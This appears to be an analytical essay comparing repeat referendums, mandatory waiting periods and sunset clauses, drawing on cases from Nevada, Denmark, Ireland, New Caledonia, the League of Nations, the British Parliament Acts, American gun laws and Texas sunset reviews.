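The abortion rights and voter identification amendments are useful to compare because they appeared on the same two ballots, so nearly the same people voted on both each time. The abortion amendment puts a right to abortion until fetal viability into the constitution. The other requires photo identification at the polls, or an identifying number on a postal ballot. Total votes on each fell by about a quarter between 2024 and 2026. Support for abortion rights fell by about one percentage point, while support for voter identification fell by eleven.

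Judging by the money reported by the middle of 2026, neither fall came from heavy advertising like that of 2018. Supporters of the abortion amendment had raised $13.2 million for the first vote, according to Ballotpedia's *Nevada Question 6, Right to Abortion Initiative (2026)*, but only about $815,000 in the first half of 2026, most of it unspent, according to The Nevada Independent. The main committee behind voter identification had raised $3,000, and its opponents reported no contributions.

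The Nevada Independent's *A blue bloodbath* (2026) described the election as the best night in decades for Nevada's Democrats, who mostly opposed the voter identification rule. An electorate that leaned further towards them would also help explain why the rule lost ground, but then support for abortion rights should have risen. The number of no votes on voter identification rose by about 26,000 while the total vote shrank by 342,000, so some people who voted no must have voted yes in 2024 or not voted on the question then.

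Nevada voters elected the Democrat Aaron Ford governor with 51.5 per cent of the vote and, on the same ballot, approved the voter identification amendment he opposed (Byrne, 2026, *How statewide ballot measure results compare with candidate results*). Where legislators take the second vote, a pending amendment usually fails after a change of party control. Nevada's voters take the second vote themselves, so they could change the party in charge and still keep the amendment.

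Two years is too short an interval to catch some mistakes. In 2000 Nevadans voted by 69.6 per cent to recognise only marriages between a man and a woman, and in 2002 they confirmed it with 67.2 per cent. Under the rule, this counted as a stable majority. In 2020, 62 per cent voted for the amendment that replaced it. The second vote came too early to reflect how people's views would change over two decades.

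### Treaties that voters rejected and then approved

Nevada's second vote comes automatically. Those in Denmark and Ireland came because the government wanted them, after it had seen the first result.

| Treaty | First vote (yes) | Turnout | Second vote (yes) | Turnout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maastricht, Denmark | 49.3% (June 1992) | 83.1% | 56.7% (May 1993) | 86.5% |
| Nice, Ireland | 46.1% (June 2001) | 34.8% | 62.9% (October 2002) | 49.5% |
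| Lisbon, Ireland | 46.6% (June 2008) | 53.1% | 67.1% (October 2009) | 59.0% |

The Maastricht Treaty created the European Union and set out the path to a single currency. Danes rejected it by fewer than 50,000 votes. Seven of the eight parties in parliament, including the Socialist People's Party, which had campaigned for a no, then drew up a joint list of demands. At a summit in Edinburgh in December 1992, the other member states agreed that Denmark could stay out of the single currency, common defence and supranational cooperation on justice and policing. They also confirmed that citizenship of the Union would not replace Danish citizenship. They did not change the treaty, because every country would then have had to ratify it again.

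In 1993 Danish voters faced the same Maastricht Treaty they had rejected in 1992, but with exemptions for Denmark. They voted in further referendums to stay out of the euro in 2000, to keep the justice exemption in 2015, and to give up the defence exemption in 2022. The 1992 no vote thus shaped Danish policy for thirty years. Some Danes remained opposed, and on the night of the second vote a protest in Copenhagen turned into a riot. Police fired into the crowd and wounded at least eleven people.

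The Treaty of Nice changed the European Union's institutions so that it could admit new members, mostly from central and eastern Europe. Ireland must hold a referendum on EU treaties that go beyond what its constitution already allows. After voters rejected the treaty in 2001, the government set up a National Forum on Europe for public debate, and in June 2002 it obtained declarations from the other member states that nothing in the treaty affected Ireland's military neutrality. It also changed the proposed constitutional amendment so that Ireland could not join a common European defence without another referendum.

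The no vote barely changed, from 529,478 in 2001 to 534,887 in 2002, while the yes vote roughly doubled, from 453,461 to 906,317. Some people will have switched sides in each direction, but the simplest reading is that opponents of the treaty stayed opposed and many people who had stayed at home in 2001 turned out to support it. Turnout in the first vote was only 35 per cent, which made the result a weak guide to what the country wanted.

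On the Lisbon treaty, which replaced a failed European constitution, the no vote by contrast fell from 862,415 to 594,606 although turnout rose, so many opponents must have switched or stayed at home. Between the votes, European leaders had promised that every member state would keep its own European commissioner, where the treaty had provided for a smaller commission, and had given Ireland legal guarantees on taxation, neutrality, abortion, the family and education. Ireland's banks had also collapsed and unemployment had roughly doubled, which gave voters who were frightened for the economy a new reason, unrelated to the guarantees, to stay close to the rest of Europe. The result does not show how much of the change was due to the concessions and how much to the economic crisis.

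### Three votes in New Caledonia

New Caledonia's votes grew out of a violent conflict in the 1980s between supporters of independence, most of them indigenous Kanak, and loyalists, many of them of European descent. The Nouméa Accord of 1998 postponed a vote on full sovereignty for up to twenty years, during which France would gradually transfer powers to local institutions. If voters rejected sovereignty, a third of the members of the territory's Congress could ask for another vote within two years, and they could ask once more after a second rejection. After a third rejection, the parties would meet to discuss the situation.

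The Nouméa Accord settled some things that an ordinary referendum leaves open. Both sides agreed on the number of referendums twenty years in advance, when neither knew who would benefit. They restricted the electorate to people with long-standing ties to the territory, so that recent arrivals could not swing the result. New Caledonia would keep the powers already transferred to it whatever the result, so a no vote would not cancel the independence side's gains.

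| Date | Yes | No | Turnout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 November 2018 | 43.3% | 56.7% | 81.0% |
| 4 October 2020 | 46.7% | 53.3% | 85.7% |
| 12 December 2021 | 3.5% | 96.5% | 43.9% |

The first two votes went relatively well. Turnout was high in the first and higher in the second, the gap between the two sides narrowed, and both sides accepted the results. Pro-independence members of Congress then asked for the third vote, and the French government scheduled it for December 2021.

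Covid-19 began spreading widely in New Caledonia in September 2021 and killed around 280 people within a few months, many of them Kanak. Independence leaders asked for the third independence referendum to be postponed, saying that communities in mourning could not campaign. They also pointed to a 2019 understanding that the vote would not fall between September 2021 and August 2022, to keep it separate from the French presidential election. The French government refused, and the independence parties told their supporters not to vote. In the Loyalty Islands, where almost everyone is Kanak, about one voter in twenty took part.

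France's highest administrative court settled the matter legally in June 2022, when it rejected a challenge to the third referendum because the law set no minimum turnout. Loyalists and the French government concluded that New Caledonia had voted against independence three times. The independence parties recognise the first two results but treat the third as void.

Both sides can find some support in the vote totals. The no side won 75,720 votes in 2021, down from 81,503 in 2020, so most of its supporters turned out even though it was certain to win. If the 71,533 people who voted yes in 2020 had voted yes again, no would have won by about 51% to 49%. But some loyalists stayed at home because the result was certain, and the pandemic affected both campaigns, so it is impossible to know how a contested vote would have ended.

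Fixing in advance which vote in a series will be the last raises the stakes of that vote. New Caledonia's independence parties could accept defeat in 2018 because another vote was coming, but the 2021 vote was the last, so they had more to gain by denying its legitimacy than by losing narrowly. The dispute turned violent in May 2024, when a French plan to widen the electorate for provincial elections set off riots in which more than a dozen people died. In August 2025 the main independence alliance rejected a new settlement that its own negotiators had signed weeks earlier.

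### A final yes and a repeatable no

Suppose a proposal has a 30 per cent chance of winning any given vote, and the votes are independent. If a yes is final but a no can be retried, the proposal fails only if it loses every vote. The chance of losing three votes in a row is 0.7³, or about 34 per cent, so allowing up to three votes raises its chance of passing from 30 to about 66 per cent.

| Rule | Chance that the proposal passes |
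|---|---|
| One vote | 30% |
| Two attempts, a yes is final | 51% |
| Three attempts, a yes is final | 66% |
| Ten attempts, a yes is final | 97% |
| Two yeses in a row, one attempt (Nevada) | 9% |
| Two yeses in a row, three attempts | 25% |

An unpopular proposal is therefore likely to win at least one of three votes, even though nobody has been persuaded. The 30 per cent is its chance of winning each vote, not its level of support. A proposal with steady support of 30 per cent would lose every vote.

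Real votes are not independent, because most of the same people vote for the same reasons. The more similar each result is to the last, the less another vote adds to the chance of a different outcome. If the second vote always repeated the first, three attempts would be no more likely to succeed than one. New Caledonia's first two results were only three and a half points apart. Norwegians rejected membership of the European Community in 1972 and of the European Union in 1994, with 53.5 and 52.2 per cent voting against.

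However, the side that loses the first vote tends to do better at the next. The yes share fell in 16 of 19 second votes in Nevada. It rose in all three repeat votes after the Danish and Irish defeats, and in New Caledonia in 2020. This is partly because the luck in the first result wears off, and partly because the losers know what went wrong and have more reason to campaign, while the winners may think the matter is settled. If so, a rule that requires another vote only after a yes helps opponents, and the reverse rule helps supporters.

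Proposers can gain even more if they choose the date, because they can wait until the polls look good rather than accept a random draw each time. In the Irish case, the government also decided whether to hold another vote, and it had no reason to call one after a yes vote.

Defenders of repeat votes argue that voters who reject a treaty may object to only part of it, and that a government that removes that part should be able to ask again. The Danish exemptions are the best example. They also argue that it would be odd to bind people forever to an answer they no longer hold. Ireland rejected divorce in 1986, with 63.5 per cent against, and approved it in 1995, with 50.3 per cent in favour, and few people would say the first vote should have been final. They add that a no usually leaves things as they are, so the question can be put again without any option having been lost, whereas a yes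 to a treaty or to independence may be impossible to take back.

In New Caledonia the asymmetry had a further justification. France took the islands in 1853 without the inhabitants' consent. Independence supporters could argue that French rule had no better claim to be the default than sovereignty did, and that a people does not give up its right to independence by losing one vote.

Critics object that a government which repeats a vote only when it loses is not really consulting voters. The government needs to win only once, while its opponents have to win every time, raising money and finding volunteers for each round against the resources of the state. Ireland's second referendum on the Nice Treaty fits this objection quite closely. It was held sixteen months after the first, on the same treaty, with declarations that mostly restated what the treaty already meant, so to opponents it looked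 like pressure to give the answer the government wanted. The low turnout in the first vote, in 2001, is a fair answer to part of the objection.

The strength of the objection depends on what changed between the votes and who decided to hold another. It is weak in Denmark's case, where the terms had changed and a party from the no side had helped write them. It is weaker still in New Caledonia's, where both sides had agreed to the repeat votes long before. It would be strong against a government that changed nothing and waited for better polls.

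If a no can be revisited and a yes cannot, as the defenders argue, there is good reason to let people retry a no, and just as good reason to test a yes before acting on it. Neither the treaty votes nor the Nouméa Accord required a second vote to confirm a yes. A yes of 50.1 per cent in 2018 would have made New Caledonia independent, while a Nevada rule on identity cards, which later voters can repeal, had to win two votes. The last line of the table combines retries with confirmation. Supporters get three attempts, but each attempt has to win twice in a row. A proposal with a 30 per cent chance at each vote then passes about one time in four, slightly less often than under a single vote.

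## Mandatory waiting periods

Under a pure waiting period, a group votes once, and its decision takes effect at the end of the wait unless somebody withdraws it. Doubters therefore have to get the question reopened, whereas a required second vote would make supporters win again. Someone who signs a contract on the doorstep can cancel it with a letter, but voters who change their minds cannot reverse their decision until a government, a parliament or a petition gives them another vote. If there is no way to get one, the wait delays a mistaken decision without letting voters correct it.

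### What can change during a wait

Elster (2007), in *Explaining Social Behavior*, points out that emotions have a short half-life, so any obstacle to acting at once may be a remedy for them. He adds that public authorities count on this when they make people wait, and that people rarely impose such delays on themselves. A few days may be enough for one person's rage to fade, but a national mood lasts longer because politicians and newspapers keep renewing it. Gallup found that 90 per cent of Americans approved of President George W. Bush shortly after the attacks of September 2001, and about 80 per cent still did six months later. Approval of a president is only a loose measure of public feeling, but a waiting period as short as South Korea's twenty days of public notice for a constitutional amendment would have ended with that feeling near its height.

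A survey of a dam site may take six weeks, while the effects of a new currency take years to appear. A waiting period that ends before the inquiry reports has the drawbacks of delay without the benefit of new information, so it makes more sense to tie the wait to the report than to the calendar. Waiting for information also helps only if the information could change the decision. In a paper on when legal rules should take effect, Fagan and Khan summarise an earlier model in which lawmakers delay a rule when the legal environment is becoming more certain and the rule's immediate benefits are small.

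Opponents also need time to read the text, raise money and find allies, which can matter even if nobody changes their mind. In Switzerland, citizens can force a referendum on a federal law by collecting 50,000 signatures within 100 days of its publication, and ordinary laws do not take effect in the meantime. A three-day wait would let tempers cool but make such a petition almost impossible. A hundred days is enough for the petition but far too short to learn how a similar law has worked abroad.

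Organising can also harden positions, because people who have given money, made speeches and recruited their neighbours find it harder to accept a compromise than they would have at the start. A wait can also give one side time to act first. If a council announces that a ban on felling in a forest will start in six months, the owner can fell the trees before then. A wait before an irreversible act therefore needs to bind everyone who could do something irreversible while it lasts.

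### Who decides the timing

In *Timing Rules and Legal Institutions*, Gersen and Posner (2007) write that a law's timing can matter as much as its content because it determines when costs and benefits arrive and therefore who gets them. They argue that legislatures do and should use timing rules to reduce agency problems, in which representatives serve interests other than those of the people they act for. These problems can arise between legislators and the public or inside the legislature, for example when leaders rush a long bill past members who have not read it. Gersen and Posner also see timing rules as a remedy for failures of deliberation.

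A legislature that makes its own timing rule can usually suspend it too. The United States House of Representatives has had a rule giving members three days to study a bill before voting. According to a paper from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, the House passed 11 of 26 spending bills after waiving the rule. Even without a waiver, members often could not get copies until a day or more after the filing. The rule also lapsed in the last days of each session, which gave leaders a reason to hold controversial bills until then. The paper is advocacy against public spending, but the same weakness affects any waiting period that a majority can waive when it wants to act quickly.

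Legislators can also use delay to make a decision easier. Fagan, in *Political Paralysis and Timing Rules*, discusses "sunrise" rules, under which a law takes effect long after it passes. Lawmakers who would reject a painful reform today may accept one that starts later. That may be a good way to pass an overdue reform, but it is a poor safeguard for an irreversible one, since a majority may be less careful about burdens that fall on its successors. The delay protects those successors only if they can still repeal the law easily.

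### The Bryan treaties

William Jennings Bryan, the American secretary of state from 1913 to 1915, wanted governments to wait before going to war. His *Letter to Senator Stone*, written to the chairman of the Senate's foreign relations committee, describes the treaty with El Salvador of 7 August 1913 as the first of a series. Bryan signed about thirty of these treaties, and about twenty came into force. They covered disputes "of every nature whatsoever", whereas governments had usually excluded questions of national honour and vital interest from their arbitration treaties.

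In one of the treaties, whose text the State Department publishes, the two governments agree "not to declare war or begin hostilities" until a permanent commission has investigated and reported. According to the encyclopedia entry *Bryan Treaties*, each government nominated one of its own citizens and one foreigner to such a commission, and these four chose a fifth member from a third country. The commission had a year to report unless the parties agreed on a shorter or longer time, according to *Effect of Mr. Bryan's Peace Treaties*, a law-journal comment from 1915. The report was not binding, and the governments were free to go to war once it was issued.

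Bryan saw that one side might use the year to arm. Under his early treaties with Central American states, both parties promised not to enlarge their military or naval programmes during an investigation unless a third power threatened them. The later treaties with Britain and France did not include this promise.

No government used a Bryan commission to stop a war. Germany accepted the idea in principle but never signed a treaty. When a German submarine sank the British liner *Lusitania* in May 1915, killing 128 Americans, Bryan urged President Woodrow Wilson to offer Germany the same year of inquiry anyway. Wilson refused, and Bryan resigned in June rather than sign a second, sterner protest. The United States did not declare war until April 1917, nearly two years later, although no treaty required it to wait. Germany had by then resumed unrestricted submarine attacks, which gave Wilson new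 grounds for war.

The only known use of a commission was to settle compensation for the murders of Orlando Letelier, a former Chilean ambassador, and his American colleague Ronni Moffitt, whom agents of Chile's secret police killed with a car bomb in Washington in 1976. In 1990 Chile and the United States agreed to refer the case to a commission under their 1914 treaty, and in January 1992 it set the payment at about $2.6 million. The procedure worked, but neither country was about to attack the other. The treaties provide almost no evidence on whether a year's wait prevents war, because most of the governments that signed one with the United States were unlikely to fight it anyway, and the government that did fight it had not signed.

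### Three months under the League of Nations

The governments that founded the League of Nations after the First World War put a similar wait into its treaty, the Covenant. They had the summer of 1914 in mind, when Austria-Hungary gave Serbia 48 hours to answer an ultimatum and most of Europe's great powers were at war within two weeks.

Under Article 12 of the League of Nations Covenant, members agreed to take any dispute likely to cause a rupture to arbitration or to the League's Council, and not to go to war until three months after the award or the Council's report. A later amendment added courts as a third option. The Council had six months to report, so the wait could last nine months. After that, a state could lawfully go to war unless all Council members outside the dispute had agreed on a report and the other side was complying with it.

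The League's best-known success in stopping a war came under Article 11, which allowed the Council to take up any threat of war at once, and not through the three-month waiting period. In October 1925 Greek troops crossed into Bulgaria after a shooting at the border. Bulgaria appealed to the League, the president of the Council told both governments to stop, and the Greeks withdrew within days. It also helped that Greece was a small country facing great powers that agreed with one another.

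Italy's attack on Ethiopia tested Article 12. Soldiers of the two countries clashed at the oasis of Walwal in December 1934, and Ethiopia took the dispute to the League. An arbitration commission reported on 3 September 1935 that neither side was to blame. Italy invaded on 3 October, one month into the three-month wait and four days before the Council adopted its own report. The Council concluded that Italy had gone to war in disregard of Article 12, and about fifty states imposed economic sanctions. The sanctions excluded oil, and Italy had conquered Ethiopia by May 1936.

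The ten months between the clash and the invasion helped Italy, which used them to ship troops and supplies to its neighbouring colonies. Britain meanwhile stopped arms sales to both countries, which hurt Ethiopia far more because it had hardly any arms industry. Article 12 prohibited going to war but not preparing for it. A faster procedure might not have saved Ethiopia, since Mussolini had decided on conquest and the other powers would not fight him. But a law-abiding government that waits while its opponent arms can end up worse off than it would have been with no procedure.

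Article 12 could also be evaded because it covered only "war", not all hostilities. Japan occupied Manchuria from September 1931 without declaring war and insisted that no war existed. Bryan's wording, which also barred hostilities, would have been harder to evade.

### The House of Lords and the Parliament Acts

Until 1911 the House of Lords, the unelected upper chamber of the British parliament, could reject any bill outright. The Parliament Acts of 1911 and 1949 replaced this veto with a power to delay. A public lawyer explains in LabourList's *The fate of the assisted dying bill* (2026) that if the House of Commons passes the same bill in two successive sessions and the Lords does not pass it the second time, the Speaker of the Commons certifies it and it becomes law. The 1911 Act required three sessions. There must also be at least a year between the first Commons debate on the principle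 of the bill and the last Commons vote on it in the second session.

The House of Lords can delay bills that deal only with taxing and spending for one month. It keeps its full veto over any bill to extend the life of a parliament beyond five years. Without this veto, a majority in the Commons could postpone the election at which voters might replace it.

The Acts require the Commons to pass the bill again as well as wait, but no election need come between its votes, and much the same members usually cast them. Seven bills have become law this way, according to The Independent's *Assisted dying supporters reject bullying claims as use of Parliament Act raised*. The most recent was the ban on hunting with dogs in 2004. The number is small partly because, as LabourList's lawyer notes, peers know that the Commons can prevail and so seldom refuse a bill.

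In one of the first uses of the 1911 Act, opponents of a bill armed themselves during the waiting period. The government introduced a bill for Irish self-government in April 1912, and everyone could see that it would become law in about two years. In September 1912 nearly half a million unionists in Ulster, who wanted to stay under direct rule from London, signed pledges against it. They formed an armed volunteer force in 1913 and landed about 25,000 rifles in April 1914, while Irish nationalists raised a force of their own. The bill became law in September 1914, together with an act suspending it until the end of the European war, and it never took effect. Unionists might have armed themselves in any case, but the two-year delay meant they knew roughly how long they had to prepare, and the two sides were no closer to agreement when it ended.

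In 2026, campaigners threatened to use the Parliament Acts over a bill that would have let adults in England and Wales with less than six months to live apply for help to end their lives, subject to approval by two doctors and an expert panel. As with the death penalty, a later repeal could not have undone the deaths. The Commons backed the bill by a majority of 55 in November 2024 and a majority of 23 (314 to 291) in June 2025. Opponents in the Lords then tabled more than 1,200 amendments, and seven peers tabled or sponsored over 800 of them, according to LBC's *Over 100 peers say Lords 'failed' on assisted dying*. Parliament could debate the bill only on Fridays because it came from an individual MP, not the government. It ran out of time in April 2026, as Associated Press' *Time runs out for assisted dying bill for England and Wales* (2026) reported.

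Supporters had raised the Acts as early as January, when Lord Falconer, the bill's sponsor in the Lords, suggested that it could become law by spring 2027. The following month Kenyon (2026), in *MPs plot to stop Lords from killing assisted dying bill*, reported that a cross-party group of MPs planned to reintroduce the original text. They had to keep to that text because the Acts apply only to the same bill. The Commons could include changes the Lords had already made, but could only suggest other amendments for the Lords to adopt. Supporters who changed the bill to meet critics' objections therefore risked losing the power to override the Lords.

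The Labour MP Lauren Edwards brought the bill back in September (Macdonald, *Why assisted dying bill is returning to Parliament*, 2026). MPs voted it down on 11 September (PoliticsHome, *MPs Vote Down Assisted Dying Bill*, 2026), so the Acts were never used. The count was 286 to 270, according to *British Parliament Defeats Bill to Legalize Assisted Suicide* (2026) from LifeNews, which opposes the bill.

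On those figures, the yes vote fell by 44 between June 2025 and September 2026, while the no vote fell by only 5. No general election took place in that time, so most of the change came from sitting members who switched sides or stayed away. Keir Starmer, who had voted yes twice as prime minister, had left office, and his successor, Andy Burnham, chose not to vote. The totals do not show how many members reconsidered the bill and how many were tired of it or following the new prime minister's example.

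Before the vote, more than a hundred peers wrote to MPs that delaying tactics by a small minority had undermined trust in the Lords. Those who tabled the amendments said they were repairing an unsafe bill. If the September vote was the better-informed one, the delay prevented a wrong approval. If not, some terminally ill people lost a choice that MPs had twice been willing to give them. If only a wait had been required after June 2025, the bill would have become law despite the change in the Commons.

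### Handgun purchases

The effect of a wait is hard to isolate in these political cases because so much else was happening at the same time. It is easier to measure in decisions made by individuals. Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin (2017), in *Handgun Waiting Periods Reduce Gun Deaths*, collected every change in American state laws on waiting periods between 1970 and 2014. They compared the change in gun deaths in states that adopted a wait, typically of two to seven days, with the change in other states over the same years. States with a wait had about 17 per cent fewer gun homicides than they would otherwise have had, or 36 fewer a year in an average state. Killings by other means did not change significantly, so people who could not get a gun at once do not seem to have used another weapon instead.

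States that adopt waiting periods may differ from other states in ways that also affect violence. The researchers therefore looked separately at the Brady Act, a federal law that from February 1994 to November 1998 imposed a five-day wait on 19 states that had none. The estimate was again 17 per cent. This is stronger evidence because those states had not chosen the wait, but the law also introduced background checks, so the researchers had to separate the two effects statistically.

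Gun suicides fell by 7 to 11 per cent in the main analysis, but this result did not hold when the researchers allowed each state its own long-term trend. Some estimates suggested that some people had switched to other methods of suicide.

Later research casts doubt on the homicide figure. *State Policies Regulating Firearms and Changes in Firearm Mortality* (2024) estimated that, from the fifth year after waiting periods began, gun homicides were 0.99 times the rate expected without the law (95 per cent interval 0.87 to 1.14). That interval excludes a fall of 17 per cent, which would be a ratio of 0.83. *Trends and Disparities in Non-fatal Firearm Injuries among Working-Age Adults* describes the evidence as better for suicides than for homicides, and gives two to seven days as the most effective length. A short wait plausibly saves some lives, but the studies disagree about whether it prevents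 homicides, suicides or both.

### Sleeping on an offer

Economists have tested delay more directly with the ultimatum game. One player proposes how to split a sum of money, and the other accepts or rejects the split. If the split is rejected, neither player gets anything. Many people turn down a low offer out of anger at its unfairness, although accepting it would leave them better off.

In *Let me sleep on it* (Grimm and Mengel, 2010), 168 students in Maastricht played for ten euros. Half the responders decided as soon as they saw the offer, while the others first filled in a questionnaire that took about ten minutes. *Cooling-Off in Negotiations* (Oechssler, Roider and Schmitz, 2008) reports a larger internet experiment with 1,250 participants, mostly German students. Proposers could offer only an even split or eight to two. After responders had decided, they learned that they could revise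 their answer 24 hours later. Some participants played for cash, and others played for lottery tickets with the same expected value, where six prizes of 500 euros stood in for higher stakes.

| Experiment and offer | Wait | Accepted without the wait | Accepted after the wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grimm and Mengel, 1 euro of 10 | 10 minutes | 0% | 66% |
| Grimm and Mengel, 2 euros of 10 | 10 minutes | 16% | 75% |
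| Oechssler and colleagues, 2 of 10 in cash | 24 hours | 57% | 61% |
| Oechssler and colleagues, 2 of 10 in lottery tickets | 24 hours | 72% | 79% |

The ten-minute wait had a much larger effect than the wait of a whole day. The samples in Maastricht were small, with 42 responders in each group and only some of them facing low offers, so the exact percentages mean little. The designs also differed in a way that matters for politics. The Maastricht responders waited before answering, while the German ones had already committed to an answer and may have been reluctant to contradict it. If that explains the difference in effect, a wait before the first vote should do more than a wait after it.

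After the wait, slightly more cash players than lottery players changed their minds. Only the lottery players' acceptance rate rose significantly, which on its own would suggest that people reconsider more readily when more is at stake. Of the 94 cash players who received the unfair offer, nine moved from rejection to acceptance and six moved the other way, so most of the changes cancelled out. Of the 112 lottery players who received it, eleven moved to acceptance and three to rejection.

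It is also unclear whether the later answers were better. Someone who refuses an insulting offer gives up two euros to punish unfairness, and may be right to do so. In the Maastricht experiment, proposers knew about the delay, and because responders accepted more low offers after it, the most profitable offer fell from five euros to one. A government that expects public anger to pass could likewise propose harsher terms. Grimm and Mengel mention that public administrations tend to release bad news on Friday afternoons.

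### Why the individual evidence transfers poorly

Voters in a referendum have usually had weeks or months to think, so any effect that ten minutes, a night's sleep or five days can have on an angry person has already happened by polling day, before any further wait begins. The experiments on these short delays are more relevant to a small body that acts within days of a shock. Congress authorised the use of military force on 14 September 2001, three days after the attacks, and a week's delay could at least have given members time to consider how broad the wording was.

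The participants also hardly discussed the experiment while they waited. Of the German responders who changed their minds, only one reported having talked to anybody about it. Voters often talk to each other, and parties and campaigners try to keep them angry through the months when their anger would otherwise fade. Politicians who have taken a public position have more to lose by changing it than an anonymous student does.

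A waiting period for gun purchases can save lives by delaying a few dangerous buyers among many thousands, but a wait before a collective decision changes the outcome only if enough people move in the same direction to change the majority. Individual lapses of temper tend to cancel out in a large electorate, as most of the changes among the cash players did, but errors that voters share do not. If most voters believe a false claim about a treaty, they will still believe it after a week unless somebody refutes it in that time. The length of the wait for an electorate should therefore depend mainly on how long it takes to investigate the claims and organise an opposition.

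## Sunset clauses, scheduled review and reversible stages

Some claims about a measure can be checked only once it is in force, however long the delay beforehand. Legislatures and treaty-makers therefore also use procedures that reopen a decision after it has taken effect. These procedures differ mainly in what happens if nobody acts when the scheduled date arrives.

A law with a sunset clause ends if the legislature does nothing, while a law under scheduled review continues. With reversible stages, each new step needs its own licence. If nobody grants the next licence, the project stops, and the group can still undo the earlier steps.

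### Who has to win the next vote

*Temporary Legislation* (Gersen, 2007) describes temporary and permanent laws as formally different only in their default, since a legislature can extend one and repeal the other. The default matters because blocking a bill is much easier than passing one. In the United States, a bill has to pass the House of Representatives and the Senate and then get past the president's veto. Opponents of a permanent law must do this to repeal it, while supporters of a temporary law must do it to renew it. If the House supports a law and the Senate opposes it, the law stays in force if it is permanent and expires if it is temporary.

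Early American politicians debated whether laws should expire. In the first Congress, Elbridge Gerry argued that a tariff act without an end date would let the president or a single house block its repeal, and Congress added one. The Constitution limits army funding to two years at a time. Alexander Hamilton defended the limit because members would have to vote openly on keeping an army, and the opposition would have a regular chance to warn the public. Thomas Jefferson wanted every law and constitution to expire after 19 years because he believed no generation may bind the next. James Madison replied that generations have no clear boundaries and that each approaching expiry would bring instability and faction.

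Gersen's case for temporary laws is mostly about information. A legislature knows more at the second vote than at the first, so a renewal vote helps most when the first decision was likely to be wrong. He favours temporary laws for newly recognised risks such as terrorism, because a frightened Congress can act at once and leave the long-term commitment until the alarm has faded. A waiting period, by contrast, delays the response as well as the commitment.

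Gersen also raises two problems. Lawmakers may examine a bill less carefully because it is temporary, and they may ignore what they learn while it is in force. Congress extended a tax credit for hiring certain groups of workers, and later made it permanent, despite extensive evidence that it had hardly changed hiring. Yet it let a tax break for employer-provided legal services expire in 1992. Gersen concludes that neither automatic renewal nor automatic expiry is the norm, though his evidence was only anecdotal. Kysar (2011), in *Lasting legislation*, is more sceptical and argues that sunset clauses lack the benefits their supporters claim and harm the political process. Kysar particularly doubts that they give lawmakers better information or more flexibility.

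### The Texas Sunset Commission

Since 1977 Texas law has set closing dates for many state agencies, typically twelve years ahead, which take effect unless the legislature passes a bill to continue the agency. According to the Sunset Commission's *Sunset in Texas* (2025), a commission of ten legislators and two members of the public reviews each agency first. Its staff study the agency, then the commission holds a public hearing and votes on recommendations to the legislature. If no bill passes, the agency may take up to a year to wind down.

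The Texas Sunset Commission has carried out 603 reviews, according to its *Impact of Sunset Reviews*. The legislature has abolished 42 agencies and programmes outright (7 per cent of the number of reviews) and another 54 by moving or merging their functions (9 per cent). The rate must be higher among agencies that face a real threat, because Texas law exempts some bodies, such as river authorities, from abolition. That exemption protected nine of the twelve bodies under review in 2024 and 2025, according to the commission's *Compliance Report* (2025). In one earlier session, legislators continued 14 agencies, abolished one, abolished another but moved its functions, and gave the Office of State-Federal Relations two more years, according to the commission's *Summary of Sunset Legislation 80th Legislature* (2007).

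A bill introduced in the Texas Legislature in 2025 would postpone the state prison department's closing date from 2025 to 1 September 2027. The department would close then unless legislators continued it, while the Ethics Commission would be reviewed but not abolished. Nobody expects Texas to manage without a prison department, so the date works mainly as a deadline for reform. The legislature has to pass a bill to keep the department and can attach changes to it. The Mercatus Center's *Sunset Legislation in the States* similarly describes sunset review as a bargaining tool that makes the legislature's veto over the executive credible.

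An expiry date also gives bargaining power to anyone willing to let the deadline go by. In 2017 the Texas legislature's regular session ended without a bill to continue the Texas Medical Board, which licenses doctors. At the time, Dan Patrick, who presides over the state Senate, was demanding that the House pass bills on property tax and on transgender people's use of public toilets. The governor called a special session, in which legislators extended the board's life. The Texas Public Policy Foundation, a conservative think tank, complains that because the legislature has to pass sunset bills, special interests can use them to enlarge government.

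In 2025 the Texas legislature ended the state's Lottery Commission by not passing the bill to renew it, but a separate law moved the lottery to another department, so ticket sales continued. Quandt, in *The Economic Effects of Sunset Laws*, summarises a study of sunset laws across American states and reports the most consistent gains where the laws apply to agencies. Quandt thinks sunset laws work best when the threat of expiry is credible and renewal is an active choice. The lottery's managers faced a credible threat, but the prison service hardly did.

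### American surveillance powers

Congress passed the USA PATRIOT Act in October 2001, six weeks after the September attacks, and set about half of its new powers to expire at the end of 2005. It renewed most of them in March 2006 after an intense debate. Section 215 let investigators obtain business records with a court order. From 2006 a secret court allowed the National Security Agency to use the section to collect records of Americans' phone calls in bulk. Congress renewed the section in 2010 and 2011, when the public did not know about the programme.

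An expiry date forces a vote, but the vote can correct a mistake only if legislators and voters know the facts. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor, revealed that the US National Security Agency was using Section 215 of the Patriot Act to collect Americans' phone records in bulk. The next expiry date was more useful than earlier ones. Section 215 expired in June 2015, and Congress restored it within days, but with changes that ended the bulk collection.

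In March 2020 Section 215 expired again, along with powers to tap a suspect who keeps changing phones and to watch foreign suspects with no known link to a terrorist group. The House had passed a renewal bill that month, and the Senate passed an amended version in May by 80 votes to 16. President Donald Trump then threatened a veto, and House leaders withdrew the bill. The powers stayed expired even though both houses had voted to renew them in some form. If they had been permanent, the same deadlock would have kept them in force.

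*The Pivotal Politics of Temporary Legislation* models renewal votes and finds that they depend on which permanent policy would apply after expiry and whether certain key legislators find it acceptable. The lapse of 2020 fits that model quite well. Investigators fell back on a narrower rule from 1998 and could still use the expired powers in investigations that had begun before the lapse, so Congress could accept the lapse without agreeing on a renewal. The expiry clause did not require the agencies to destroy the records they had already collected.

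### Two treaties

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons allows only five of its members to have nuclear weapons and commits them to negotiate on disarmament. It took effect in 1970 with an initial term of 25 years, because some governments without the weapons did not want to bind themselves permanently before seeing how it worked. After 25 years, the members had to meet and decide by majority vote whether to make the treaty permanent or extend it for one or more fixed periods. The text did not give them the option of ending it.

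In May 1995 the members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty made it permanent without a vote. They also agreed to strengthen the reviews held every five years, and adopted principles for disarmament and a resolution calling for a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction. Supporters of permanence argued that a country will give up nuclear weapons more readily if it can rely on its neighbours to do so permanently. Critics objected that the countries without nuclear weapons were giving up their best means of pressing the five recognised nuclear powers to disarm.

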